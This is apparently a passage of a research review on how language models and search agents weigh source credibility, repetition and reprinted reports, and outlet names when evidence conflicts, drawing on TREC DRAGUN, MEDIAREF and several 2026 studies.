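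*On the Viability of Exploiting Large Language Models for Misinformation Annotation*, by Landrove, Fernández-Pichel and Losada, compares a model's credibility labels with those of human assessors. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, the text of health pages that TREC's assessors had already graded, and asked it to grade each page from 0 to 2 for usefulness, supportiveness and credibility. They tried 32 versions of the prompt on repeated samples of 1,000 pages from the 2021 collection.

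Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters. It is 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. With the best prompts, kappa reached 0.59 for usefulness and 0.50 for supportiveness. For credibility, it stayed between 0.00 and 0.04. Human assessors don't agree closely on credibility either, but an earlier study found a median kappa of 0.44 between them.

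In one case, the model gave high credibility to a page that discussed ankle braces and Achilles tendinitis and was selling a brace. The assessors had rated the page low. The human labels also had errors. One assessor recorded that a page did not support the claim that cancer can be inherited, when it plainly did.

The prompt included the page's text but didn't separately name its publisher, so GPT-4o-mini may have lacked the clue that Yang and Menczer's models relied on. Landrove and colleagues saw similar trends in a preliminary test of Llama 3 8B, but didn't test a large model. The result is evidence against using a small LLM to grade credibility, but it doesn't show that the strongest models of late 2026 would fail the same way.

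### Investigating a source

A reader who doesn't know a source can look it up. Historians call this source criticism, and they ask who produced a document, who paid for it and what the author wanted. *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (Schlichtkrull, 2024) proposes that models should do the same. In a preliminary test, a popular chatbot with web search denied war crimes after relying on Syrian state news.

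A media background check is a short text about an outlet, covering things like its ownership, funding, political stance and failed fact-checks. It gives reasons that a reader can dispute, unlike a score. Schlichtkrull collected 6,709 of these checks from Media Bias/Fact Check and removed the site's own ratings. A model is given an outlet's name and has to write the background check.

GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B first wrote a check of the outlet from memory. In a second condition, a program searched Google with seven standard queries, such as one about the outlet's funding. Another model extracted short answers from the results, and the main model added them to its draft one by one. The search excluded Media Bias/Fact Check.

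GPT-3.5 scored each model's check by using 42 templates to turn the human-written check into simple facts, then comparing those facts with the model's check. Fact recall is the share of facts the model's check got right, and the error rate is the share it contradicted. Without search, GPT-3.5 recalled 22.7% of the facts and contradicted 6.2%. With search, recall rose to 26.1% and the error rate hardly changed. The scoring was noisy, since a human-written check compared with itself reached only 84.1% recall, but the models were far below that.

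These background checks, though incomplete, were useful. Eleven researchers answered questions from pairs of web pages that disagreed, and rated how hard it was to decide which page to trust, from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard). The average rating was 2.88 without background checks and 1.95 with them. The researchers also compared answers that GPT-4 had written from a single page, with and without a check on its source. They preferred the answer with the check in 165 of 220 comparisons and the one without it in 26.

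Google's results change over time and cost money, which makes such experiments hard to repeat. *MEDIAREF* (Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum, 2026) therefore provides a fixed collection of 21,921 web documents about 200 outlets, including pages that the human-written checks cited. The paper tests eight models, four of which appear below.

| Model | Recall from memory | Recall with documents | Errors from memory | Errors with documents |
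|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.3% | 29.9% | 8.3% | 9.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 24.8% | 27.8% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29.0% | 29.0% | 9.7% | 9.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.1% | 27.5% | 10.5% | 10.4% |

Every model recalled less than 30% of the facts, although many of the human writers' sources were in the collection. The procedure may partly explain this, because a keyword search and a small extraction model selected the snippets that the main model received. An agent that could choose its own searches and read whole pages might do much better. GPT-5-mini, the newest of the eight models, made the fewest errors. In 8 of the 27 checks that two of the researchers read, its output also included comments on the strength of the evidence. One comment was that a list of Democratic candidates on an outlet's website didn't prove that the outlet had endorsed them.

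### Lateral reading

Background checks cover outlets, but readers usually want to know about a particular article. Professional fact-checkers leave an unfamiliar page almost immediately to find out what others say about its publisher and claims. This habit, called lateral reading, makes them faster and more accurate than students and historians, who tend to stay on the page and look for signs of quality there.

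*Overview of the TREC 2024 Lateral Reading Track* (Zhang, Smucker and Clarke) describes the first year of a competition in which systems wrote ten questions for each of 50 news articles that a reader should investigate. Assessors graded the questions from −1 (flawed) to 4 (excellent). The best system, which used GPT-4o, averaged 2.8, between "good" (the answer would make readers more confident in their judgement) and "very good" (the answer could change their minds). GPT-4 scored 1.9 when given the assessors' instructions without examples.

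The following year, the organisers renamed the track DRAGUN and changed the scoring, after finding that the models' questions had little overlap with those the assessors wrote. For each of 30 new articles, assessors researched the open web, sometimes for several hours, and listed the questions and answers a reader should know. *Overview of the TREC 2025 DRAGUN Track* (Zhang, Smucker and Clarke) reports that the research agent Perplexity Deep Research scored highest for questions, with 0.354 out of 1. The best system based on GPT-5 scored 0.307, and ChatGPT 5 Pro Deep Research scored 0.231. The top five did not differ significantly. The models could write sensible questions, but they missed much of what the trained assessors considered important.

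Systems also wrote reports of up to 250 words on each article. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (Zhang, Smucker and Clarke, 2026) gives the results for 840 reports. On average, a report fully covered 5.0% of the assessors' answers, partly covered 7.8%, contradicted 0.8% and left out the remaining 86.4%. No report could have covered everything, because the assessors listed about 18 answers per article and had searched the open web, while the systems had to cite a fixed collection of older pages. Still, the background checks showed a similar pattern, with models leaving out far more than they got wrong.

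### Who rates the raters?

All these tests compare the models with a standard, and one website, Media Bias/Fact Check, supplies much of it. The site contributed to the list that Yang and Menczer used and supplied every human-written background check. The DRAGUN assessors also cite it. For an article in *The Verge*, a technology news site, one of the answers readers "have to know" is that the outlet has high credibility, and the reference given is Media Bias/Fact Check. A model that disagreed with the site would lose marks in several benchmarks.

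Media Bias/Fact Check's volunteers may be biased or may have missed things, as Schlichtkrull acknowledges. The site covered 29 of the 40 sources in Schlichtkrull's experiments with people, and 9 of those entries were incomplete or lacked crucial information. The political results also depend on the raters. Yang and Menczer measured lean as a difference from the human ratings, which were higher on average for left-leaning sites. We can't tell from the ratings alone whether this is because left-leaning sites are more accurate or because the raters lean left.

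Defenders of the ratings reply that the six sets in the merged list largely agree, though this is less reassuring if the raters read one another's reviews or share the same assumptions. A 2019 experiment by Pennycook and Rand, which Yang and Menczer cite, offers better support. Ordinary Americans rated news sources in line with their own politics, but when the researchers combined ratings from both sides, the result correlated strongly with the experts' ratings. Any bias the experts have therefore doesn't seem to put their ratings far from those of a politically balanced public.

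Checking the raters' evidence leads to a regress, because each background check relies on web pages that need background checks of their own. Schlichtkrull accepts that no system can establish trust for someone who trusts nothing, and suggests letting users expand a check until they reach sources they already trust.

### Small and unknown sources

Raters and models know most about prominent outlets. Nichols and colleagues graded how informative background checks on local news outlets were, and 71% scored 1 or lower out of 3. In one case, Mistral 7B wrote that there was no public record of *The Jackson Sun*, a Tennessee newspaper, failing fact-checks. This may only mean that nobody has checked the newspaper, even though it sounds like praise.

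A program that filters search results needs a rule for sources that no one has rated. *From Questions to Trust Reports* (Alwasiak, Ateia and colleagues, 2026) describes a DRAGUN entry that looked up each website in the same merged list that Yang and Menczer used. For part of its evidence, it kept only sites with a score of at least 0.7, and it gave any site missing from the list a score of 0. A careful local newspaper that no one had rated would therefore get the same score as the least reliable sites.

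The opposite policy has risks too. Searches about new rumours often return mostly obscure sites, and Yang and Menczer warn that a model forced to answer from them could spread falsehoods. A more sensible default is to treat a missing rating as missing information. The agent can then research the source or look for independent corroboration of the claim. Both take more work than looking up a score, but a wrong guess about an unknown source can be worse for the user.

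### Can an outlet's rating tell us about one article?

A rating is an average over everything an outlet publishes. Suppose one outlet is right about 90% of yes-or-no claims and another about 60%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the more accurate outlet is right with probability 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06), or about 86%. An agent with no other evidence should follow that outlet, and it can make this choice before opening either page.

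The calculation works only if the percentages describe the kind of claim in dispute. Schlichtkrull notes that an outlet may be untrustworthy only on certain subjects, such as health care or stories about one of its advertisers. If the better outlet is right about only 60% of health claims, its overall record doesn't help settle a disagreement about health. Amirshahi and colleagues' harmful pages are a real example, because they were wrong despite their high credibility grades.

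An article can also mislead without containing a false statement, by leaving out context or relying on a weak source. DRAGUN's organisers therefore told assessors to investigate the author, the main claims and the wider evidence as well as the publisher. Their 2024 instructions gave the example of a *New York Times* opinion column in which Bret Stephens argued that mask mandates did nothing during the COVID-19 pandemic, citing a review by Cochrane, a respected medical research organisation. Most raters would rate both the newspaper and Cochrane highly. But the review was inconclusive about whether encouraging people to wear masks worked, and a reader could find that out only by looking into the review.

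## Do models act on source reliability when documents disagree?

An agent that can tell good sources from bad ones must also apply that distinction when its search results disagree. It may have to weigh one careful source against several weaker ones, or detect that five pages all repeat a single report. In experiments, models tend to favour sources that sound official, but many lose this preference when a weaker source's claim appears twice.

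### How much should each source count?

Take the earlier example of two outlets, one right about 90% of the time and the other about 60%, and add more sources like the weaker one. The reader starts with no opinion, and the sources make their errors independently. If a source is right with probability r, its odds of being right are r / (1 − r), which is 9 for the strong source and 1.5 for each weak one. Odds from independent sources multiply, so their logarithms add, and the logarithm can serve as a source's weight:

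w = ln(r / (1 − r))

| Sources on one side | Combined weight | Chance they are right if the 90% source disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| One at 60% | 0.41 | 14% |
| Five at 60% | 2.03 | 46% |
| Six at 60% | 2.43 | 56% |
| Six at 60%, five of which copied the first | 0.41 | 14% |

The strong source has a weight of 2.20, so it should outweigh five weak sources but not six. Under a simple majority vote, two weak sources are enough to override the strong one, even though the strong one is right 80% of the time in that situation.

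A copied report adds no evidence, but many reports are neither copies nor fully independent. Two reporters who interviewed the same official share the official's mistakes, though each can also make their own. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, worked out an exact example with reports that are each right 65% of the time. If the errors of reports from one source have a correlation of 0.3, a second report that agrees with the first adds about half as much evidence as an independent one would, and a third adds less than a fifth. At a correlation of 0.6, the third adds almost nothing.

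An agent rarely knows any of these numbers, but it should at least give reliable sources more weight than unreliable ones and give copies no extra weight.

### Government offices, newspapers and strangers

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested whether naming a source changes which of two conflicting facts a model picks. They used invented facts and sources so that the models couldn't rely on facts learned in training. They made 7,440 pairs of descriptions of 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other entities. The descriptions in each pair were equally plausible and differed in one detail, such as a date of birth or the location of a headquarters.

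The sources were government agencies (such as the civil registry of a fictional town), newspapers with names like "The ... Herald", named individuals, and social media users such as @GrantedMortal7505. The 13 models were all open-weight, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Each model saw the two descriptions as tables, A and B, and had to choose between them. Schuster and colleagues measured source preference (SP) as a change in probability:

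SP = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

If a model gives A a probability of 0.50 without sources, and 0.70 when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user, its preference for the agency is 20 percentage points. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged this preference over all pairs.

All 13 models preferred a fact with a source to one marked "No source available". When both facts had sources, the models overall ranked government first, then newspapers, then individuals, whether named people or social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both government and newspapers above both kinds of individual. The models also favored newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title had only weak effects.

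These results don't show that the models chose well, because neither fact in a pair was true. Trusting a civil registry on dates of birth is sensible, but Schuster and colleagues point out that no ranking of sources is right in every context. In a 1951 experiment, Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Because the names were invented, the results also don't measure any preferences models have among real brands and sites. Labels can also be false, and *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) reports that a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives to evidence even when nothing in the text authenticates the claim.

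In another version of the test, the models could also choose "Can't be answered", a reasonable response to two conflicting facts with no sources. Eight of the 13 models gave this option a probability below 10%. The highest probability was 59%, from Qwen2.5 32B. Adding sources made little difference for most models.

Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, without showing them any facts. They made 15 comparisons with each model, 195 in all. In 139 of them, the model's stated preference matched its behavior and was stronger. In 38, the stated preference significantly contradicted the behavior. For example, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B favored younger people's facts over older people's, but rated older people as more credible when asked. So credibility ratings like those Yang and Menczer collected are an imperfect guide to which source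 a model will follow.

### Saying it twice

Schuster and colleagues then tested three ways of adding support to a social media claim that conflicted with a government one. The table shows how far each moved the models' source preferences on average.

| Support for the social media claim | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, from two different users | 33.9 points |
| Two identical tables, both from the same user | 30.0 points |
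| One table, credited to two users | 6.2 points |

When the table appeared twice, all 13 models switched to the social media claim, even if the same user had posted both copies. When it appeared once with two names on it, they stayed with the government's claim. The models therefore responded mainly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people supporting the claim. A second user's support might deserve some extra weight, but two users who post identical tables probably haven't checked the fact independently.

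Telling the models to assess each source's credibility and ignore repetition weakened the effect, but in most cases it didn't fully restore the original ranking.

Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues made a trainable copy of Gemma 3 4B, called the student, and kept the original as its teacher. The teacher saw a conflict with each table once, and the student saw the same conflict with one table repeated. Training penalized the student for giving different probabilities from the teacher's. To preserve its other behavior, a fifth of the penalty covered conflicts that the student also saw without repetition:

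L = 0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The student trained on newspapers and named individuals, and the researchers tested it on government agencies and social media users, with a prompt that also mentioned credibility. When a government source conflicted with an unattributed claim, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. When a government source conflicted with a social media user, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3% and the preference for the government source grew slightly.

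Gemma 3 4B is one of the smallest of the 13 models and the only one the researchers trained this way. They acknowledge that a program could simply have deleted the duplicate tables in their experiment. Deleting duplicates is harder on the web because copies often differ in wording.

### Reworded copies and reprinted news

In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) tested how reworded copies of a document affect models' answers. The GroupQA dataset pairs 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power is renewable, with 15,058 web documents. Naphade removed web addresses and dates, so the models had to rely on the text alone. For 200 questions, each model first answered without documents, then read up to ten that opposed its answer, either all different or all rewordings of one document. The table shows how often each model changed its answer.

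| Model | Different documents | Rewordings of one document |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 (a smaller version) | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |

Different documents persuaded Llama more often than rewordings of a single document when there were only one or two, but rewordings were more persuasive as the number grew. Some of the gap may have other causes. Three quarters of GroupQA's documents count as weak evidence, so a set of different documents may include several that barely argue the point. A language model also wrote the rewordings, and Schuster and colleagues cite earlier research in which models favored text written by language models. But even if both kinds of set were equally persuasive, that would be a poor result, because ten documents with separate evidence should count for much more than ten versions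 of one document.

Repetition mattered less when the model started with one document on each side of the question. In that case, extra documents with different content affected Llama more than rewordings did, but this wasn't always true of the smaller models. Naphade therefore suggests that retrieval systems should look for opposing views.

Naphade also asked Llama which document would change its answer most if removed, then removed each one to check. Llama was right for only 26% of questions. An agent's own account of which source convinced it is therefore weak evidence. Wan and colleagues found something similar for ratings of how convincing a passage is.

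Reprints are common in news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the copies came from news agencies, papers with the same owner, or syndication. The true share is probably higher, because many copies were outside the sample.

They then gave four models 80 false claims about invented people and asked whether each was true. The table shows the percentage of these claims each model accepted. For the last column, they also gave the model a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source.

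| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports with the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

A model can't know whether a claim about an invented person is false, so the important comparison is between columns. Llama and phi4 treated reprints as confirmation and ignored the note. For the two Gemini models, the increase in acceptance from one report to three was not statistically significant, and Flash accepted nearly every claim after a single report. Pro followed the note but went too far. Three reprints of a story are worth as much as one report, but Pro accepted 64% of claims with one report and none with the note. It also rejected every true claim about invented people that came with the note, so it seems to have treated the note as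 a warning instead of counting the sources.

Phi4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted fewer false claims when Metales and colleagues attributed the three identical reports to Reuters, AP and BBC News instead of invented outlets. Acceptance fell to 55% for phi4 and 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same text from three rival organisations may have looked suspicious. This result doesn't contradict the preference for institutions in Schuster's experiment, because there an official source competed with a weaker one.

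These three studies, which used different material, all found that repetition can sway a model, though Metales and colleagues found a significant effect of identical reprints only in Llama and phi4. Publishers could exploit this by posting one claim on several sites that appear to be separate. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) cites SearchGEO, a test of search agents, as evidence that coordinated publishing can manipulate what these agents endorse.

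### Does it help to tell the model about its sources?

In 2020, Iran's Mehr News Agency repeated a report that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over comments by President Macron. The BBC reported that Pogba called the story "total fake". For *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected claims like this one to see whether information about the publishers would help models decide.

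Ge and colleagues started with 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had already judged true or false, turned each into a yes-or-no question, and saved the top ten Google results. GPT-4 found pages on both sides for 611 claims, and human annotators confirmed the conflict for 287. The resulting dataset is called CONFACT. The researchers took background information on the publishers from Media Bias/Fact Check, where available, and tested three ways to use it: removing pages from unreliable sources before ranking, adding a credibility score to each passage's relevance score, or showing the model a description of the source beside each passage.

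The table gives results for the 287 claims. The first number is accuracy and the second is macro-F1, which averages performance on true and false claims.

| Method | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 70.0 / 63.8 | 77.7 / 67.8 | 76.0 / 67.9 |
| Majority vote over passages | 82.9 / 49.1 | 82.9 / 49.1 | 82.9 / 49.1 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 76.0 / 65.5 | 72.5 / 64.3 | 73.9 / 68.0 |
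| Direct answer, unreliable sources removed | 69.3 / 63.0 | 77.7 / 67.8 | 76.3 / 68.2 |
| Direct answer, credibility added to ranking | 67.3 / 60.5 | 73.9 / 61.7 | 73.5 / 64.1 |
| Direct answer with source descriptions | 72.8 / 66.5 | 78.4 / 68.1 | 78.4 / 69.8 |
| Step-by-step reasoning with source descriptions | 78.4 / 66.1 | 72.5 / 67.8 | 77.0 / 72.4 |

Accuracy is misleading here because 236 of the 287 claims are false, so a program that always answered "no" would be right 82% of the time. The majority vote did little more than that, and its two scores together imply that it recognized only 2 of the 51 true claims.

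Source descriptions raised macro-F1 for all three models, but by less than 5 points each. Removing unreliable sources had almost no effect, and adding credibility to the ranking made results worse. Ge and colleagues suggest that a single score loses much of what a description contains, and that the most credible source may not have the most relevant evidence. Yao and colleagues got a much larger benefit from filtering by authority, but they had deliberately mixed prominent and obscure sites. GPT-4o had no clear advantage over the open models when none of them had source information.

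The source descriptions helped people little in a small test with four researchers and 20 claims. Their accuracy was 49% without source information and 50% with it, and they often answered "unsure". Schlichtkrull's participants had found it easier to choose between pages when they had background checks, but that doesn't necessarily mean they chose more accurately.

Asking a model to judge the sources itself may help even less. In a preliminary experiment in *ConflictScore* (2026), the open model gpt-oss-20b judged how trustworthy its documents were before rewriting its answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Its score rose from 85.03 to 85.19.

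Some agents ignore even obvious signs that a source is unreliable. In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) replaced the search engine with a language model that wrote one page in response to each query. In one condition, every page had an address from a list of misleading and fake websites and text that looked plainly untrustworthy. Search-R1, an open agent with 7 billion parameters, answered 78–80% of questions correctly however dubious the pages looked, and declined to answer no more often. GPT-5-mini reacted more. At its lowest reasoning setting, it declined to answer 22.5% of the time, up from 14.0% with trustworthy pages. At its highest, it used up its 100 searches in 62.7% of runs, up from 32.0%.

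Trusting these dubious pages did not hurt Search-R1's performance because their facts were correct, but trusting an actual fake-news site would have. All the agents in this study used small models, either open ones with 3 to 8 billion parameters or the mini and nano versions of GPT-5.

### Arguments about contested issues

Many searches concern matters of opinion, where no source has a record of being right 90% of the time. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) measured how retrieved arguments shift a model's stance on 107 contested American issues, from gun control to keeping the penny. The arguments came from ProCon, a debate website run by Encyclopaedia Britannica. Each model chose a side after reading no arguments, arguments for one side only, three for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for both. The study tested five models on all 107 issues, and tested GPT-4o, Grok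 3 and their mini versions on only the ten issues where the first five disagreed most.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. It favored removal every time after reading only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97% of the time after reading only arguments against. With three arguments on one side and one on the other, the model sided with the majority 93% of the time when most arguments favored removal, and 59% of the time when most opposed it.

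A single argument could also outweigh a majority. When Llama 3.1 405B read only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, a US health insurance law, it opposed the law in every trial. After Triedman and Shmatikov added one argument in favor, it opposed the law in only 6.7% of trials. For eight of the nine models, a single opposing argument moved the model's stance by more than 50 points on at least one issue. These models did more than count arguments, and some may have returned to a stance they already held once a document supported it.

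Claude Opus 4 often declined to take a side when it had no arguments to read. It refused 83% of the time on gun control and more than 30% of the time on 19 issues. When it was given arguments, even evenly balanced ones, it stopped refusing. Giving a model search results can therefore lead it to take a side where it would otherwise decline.

Changing stance isn't necessarily a mistake on such questions, and explaining both sides might have been better than choosing one. Triedman and Shmatikov didn't vary who made each argument, so their results show that retrieved arguments affect a model's stance, but not whether the model would give less weight to an argument from an unreliable author.

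### What models of late 2026 can do

Shao and colleagues tested newer models on problems with exact answers. Each problem had a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources that each made three reports about it. The prompt gave the reliability of the reports, the correlation between reports from the same source, and the probability of "yes" before any reports. The model had to give the probability of "yes" given all six reports.

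Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact answer in all but one or two of 2,976 problems. Two cheaper models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, did much worse. When one source's three reports were effectively copies, Haiku gave them the weight of 2.9 independent reports instead of 1. Luna stayed too close to the starting probability. Opus and Sol could reason before answering, but Haiku and Luna had reasoning switched off, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the models themselves.

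A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source only once. This helped Haiku when the reports were copies, but it made Opus and Sol less accurate when reports from the same source were independent, because they followed the instruction exactly and discarded good evidence.

In a harder version, the prompt described the correlation only in words, at one of four levels. Opus matched the exact answer in 319 of 998 problems, and Sol in 435. They could hardly have matched it every time without the numbers, but their answers still took the described level of correlation into account.

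These results show that the best recent models can combine evidence correctly when told how reliable the sources are and which ones are connected. Shao and colleagues cite two studies, including *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026), to show that models can recognize such cues without using them. On the open web, an agent must also find the connections itself. Metales and colleagues' text-matching program detected 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the copies that language models had reworded.

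## Does a source's name outweigh how well an item meets the request?

People also use search agents to find things such as a rug under $350, a hotel near the station, or a paper on a narrow topic. Several results may be acceptable, and the best one meets the most of the user's requirements. Schuster and colleagues found that models have consistent preferences even among invented types of source. With real names, such as Amazon or the *New England Journal of Medicine*, a model can also draw on what it learned about them in training. That knowledge may help it guess what a short search result leaves out, but it may also lead it to pass over a better item.

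### Identical items under different names

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve mostly small models, including GPT-4.1 mini and nano from 2025, by asking them to choose between equivalent content attributed to different real sources. For shopping, a model saw the same product twice, with the same price and description but from different shops. For research, it saw two rewordings of the same title and abstract, each credited to a different journal or conference. For news, it saw two articles on the same topic from different outlets. A model that ignored the source would choose each option about half the time.

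Larger models had stronger preferences than smaller ones, and models with strong preferences mostly agreed with one another. The preferences also depended on the subject. The *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons for medical papers but only 19% for computer vision papers. Best Buy, an electronics retailer, won 97% for electronics and 51% for groceries.

These preferences for certain sources look sensible, and the prompts partly encouraged them. Khan and colleagues asked for the article with better journalistic standards, the paper of greater scholarly value, or the product of better quality and reliability, and a source's name is relevant evidence on all of these. They take no position on whether the preferences are desirable.

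Other results are harder to defend. GPT-4.1 nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when it saw the outlet's name, but only 53% when it saw the X handle, @apfactcheck. Models also reacted differently to an outlet's founding year than to its age, though both give the same information. If a model recognizes sources mainly by how their names look, someone could mislead it by imitating a trusted name.

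In a more realistic test, the models chose among three articles on each of 3,855 news events: one from a left-leaning outlet, one from a centrist outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the larger models' choices tended to follow the names. Articles from right-leaning outlets were chosen more often when they carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist one. Telling the models to set aside their preconceptions about sources had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets.

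### Measuring preference in real searches

In a real search, each site offers its own items, so a site may win simply because its items are better. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, tried to separate the two. Their study, from October 2026, tested twelve models as search agents, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. Most were small or low-cost models. The agents handled 4,822 requests: 1,500 for products, 786 for hotels and 2,536 for academic papers. The method had four steps:

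1. The agent writes a query and gets up to ten live web results. It can select any number of them or search again, but it can't open a page.
2. An LLM judge marks which of the user's requirements each result meets, using only the title and snippet with site names removed. The judge agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other.
3. The researchers pair results from different sites that meet exactly the same requirements.
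4. They show the agent the same list in every rotation, so that each result appears once at every position. For each position, they check whether the agent selected only the first result of a pair when it stood there, only the second, or both or neither.

The rotation cancels position effects, which can be strong in shopping. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed shopping agents a grid of eight products. GPT-4.1 strongly favored the first column, while Claude Sonnet 4 favored the two in the middle.

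A simple win rate would still depend on which rivals a site happened to face. Song and colleagues therefore used a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each site a rating β that takes its rivals into account. For items from sites a and b, the three possible outcomes have probabilities proportional to:

- only a's item selected: exp(β_a)
- only b's item selected: exp(β_b)
- both or neither selected: ν × exp((β_a + β_b) / 2)

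The number ν sets how common ties are. The average site has a rating of 0, and a site's preference score is the expected difference in selection between its items and the average site's:

τ = (exp(β) − 1) / (exp(β) + 1 + ν × exp(β / 2))

If ν is 2, for example, two equally rated sites tie half the time. A site with a rating of 0.5 then scores 0.12, meaning the agent selects its items 12 percentage points more often than equally fitting items from an average site. The researchers called a site preferred or dispreferred if its rating differed significantly from 0, and neutral otherwise. The table shows the range of scores across the twelve models, in percentage points.

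| Site | Type of request | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart | Products | +11 | +25 |
| Amazon | Products | −6 | +27 |
| Booking.com | Hotels | +6 | +21 |
| Expedia | Hotels | −21 | −3 |
| Facebook | Hotels | −52 | −19 |
| ACL Anthology (an archive of language-processing papers) | Papers | +16 | +47 |
| Medium (a blogging platform) | Papers | −26 | −5 |

The models largely agreed on which sites to favor, and they distinguished between sites of the same kind. All twelve preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target, another general retailer. Among travel sites, ten preferred Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia.

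Many of the sites that models avoided most strongly were social media: Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, YouTube and Pinterest. A Facebook post may describe a hotel that meets every requirement, but it is usually a poor place to book a room. The judge considered only the requirements in the request, so an agent that sensibly skipped such posts would appear to prefer some sources over others. This problem with the judging can't explain why models treated Walmart and Target differently.

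### When the less fitting item wins

Song and colleagues then paired results that met the same requirements, except that the better result met one more. They counted the cases where the agent selected exactly one of the two. The table gives the median across models and types of request.

| Site of the less fitting item | Site of the better item | Less fitting item won |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Dispreferred | 68% |
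| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Dispreferred | Preferred | 2% |

Dispreferred sites influenced the agents' choices more than preferred sites did. When GPT-5.6 Luna shopped for products, a less fitting item from a preferred site beat a better one from a neutral site 30% of the time. A less fitting item from a neutral site beat a better one from a dispreferred site 78% of the time. These rates would be about the same if the site made no difference. The gap would make sense if the agents were mainly screening out sites they considered unsuitable.

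The 68% leaves out cases where the agent selected both results or neither, so it is not the share of users who got a worse item. The judge also counted a requirement as met only if the title or snippet gave evidence for it, so the "less fitting" item may just have had less information there.

Suppose a user wants waterproof leather boots. A department store's snippet says only that its boots are waterproof, while a social media post mentions both features. If 70% of the store's waterproof boots are leather, and only 40% of such posts lead to boots that are still for sale, the store is the better choice. But if the store's snippet says the boots are synthetic, the store's reputation is no reason to choose them. The 68% could include both kinds of case.

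The researchers also used the same runs to identify preferred sites and to make this comparison. If a site's results had some appeal that the judge didn't measure, that appeal could both get the site labeled "preferred" and help it win the comparison.

### Hiding and swapping the name

To find out how much the name itself contributed, Song and colleagues removed the web addresses from the saved search results, replaced site names in the text with "the website", and ran eleven of the models again. When they restored this information, the average score of preferred sites rose by 5.8 points and that of dispreferred sites fell by 5.9. In nine of the eleven models, the web address alone produced more than 80% of this change. Some preference remained when the names were hidden, so part of it must have come from other differences between the items.

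The relabelling experiment used pairs of equally fitting results, one from a preferred site and one from a dispreferred site, with the names in the text masked. Each pair appeared in both orders, first with its own web addresses and then with the addresses swapped. The agent had to choose one result each time. Since every text appeared equally often under both addresses and in both positions, neither text nor position could explain an overall preference for one address.

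Models chose the item with the preferred address more often than the other in all 36 combinations of model and request type, and the difference was statistically significant in 33. GPT-5.6 Luna chose the product with the preferred address 63.5% of the time and the other 36.5%, a difference of 27 points. Its difference was 20 points for hotels and 14 for papers. Llama 4 Maverick had the largest difference in the study, 65 points for products.

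This is the study's best evidence that a name can change a choice, but it doesn't show that using the name was a mistake. The agent had to pick between two results that looked equally good, and reputation is a reasonable way to break a tie. Changing an address from Facebook to Walmart also changes the kind of page the user would expect.

### Does reputation fill in for missing details?

When a snippet lacks something the user asked about, an agent may guess it based on which site the snippet is from. In one of Song and colleagues' examples, the user wanted Star Wars children's clothing for under $50. Neither the Walmart snippet nor the eBay snippet gave a price, and the agent chose Walmart because of "typical Walmart pricing".

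To test this explanation, the researchers gave five models pairs of products that fit the request equally well, one from a preferred site and one from a dispreferred site. They then added the same acceptable price to both. In separate runs, they changed the instructions instead of adding a price. The table shows how often each model chose the product from the preferred site.

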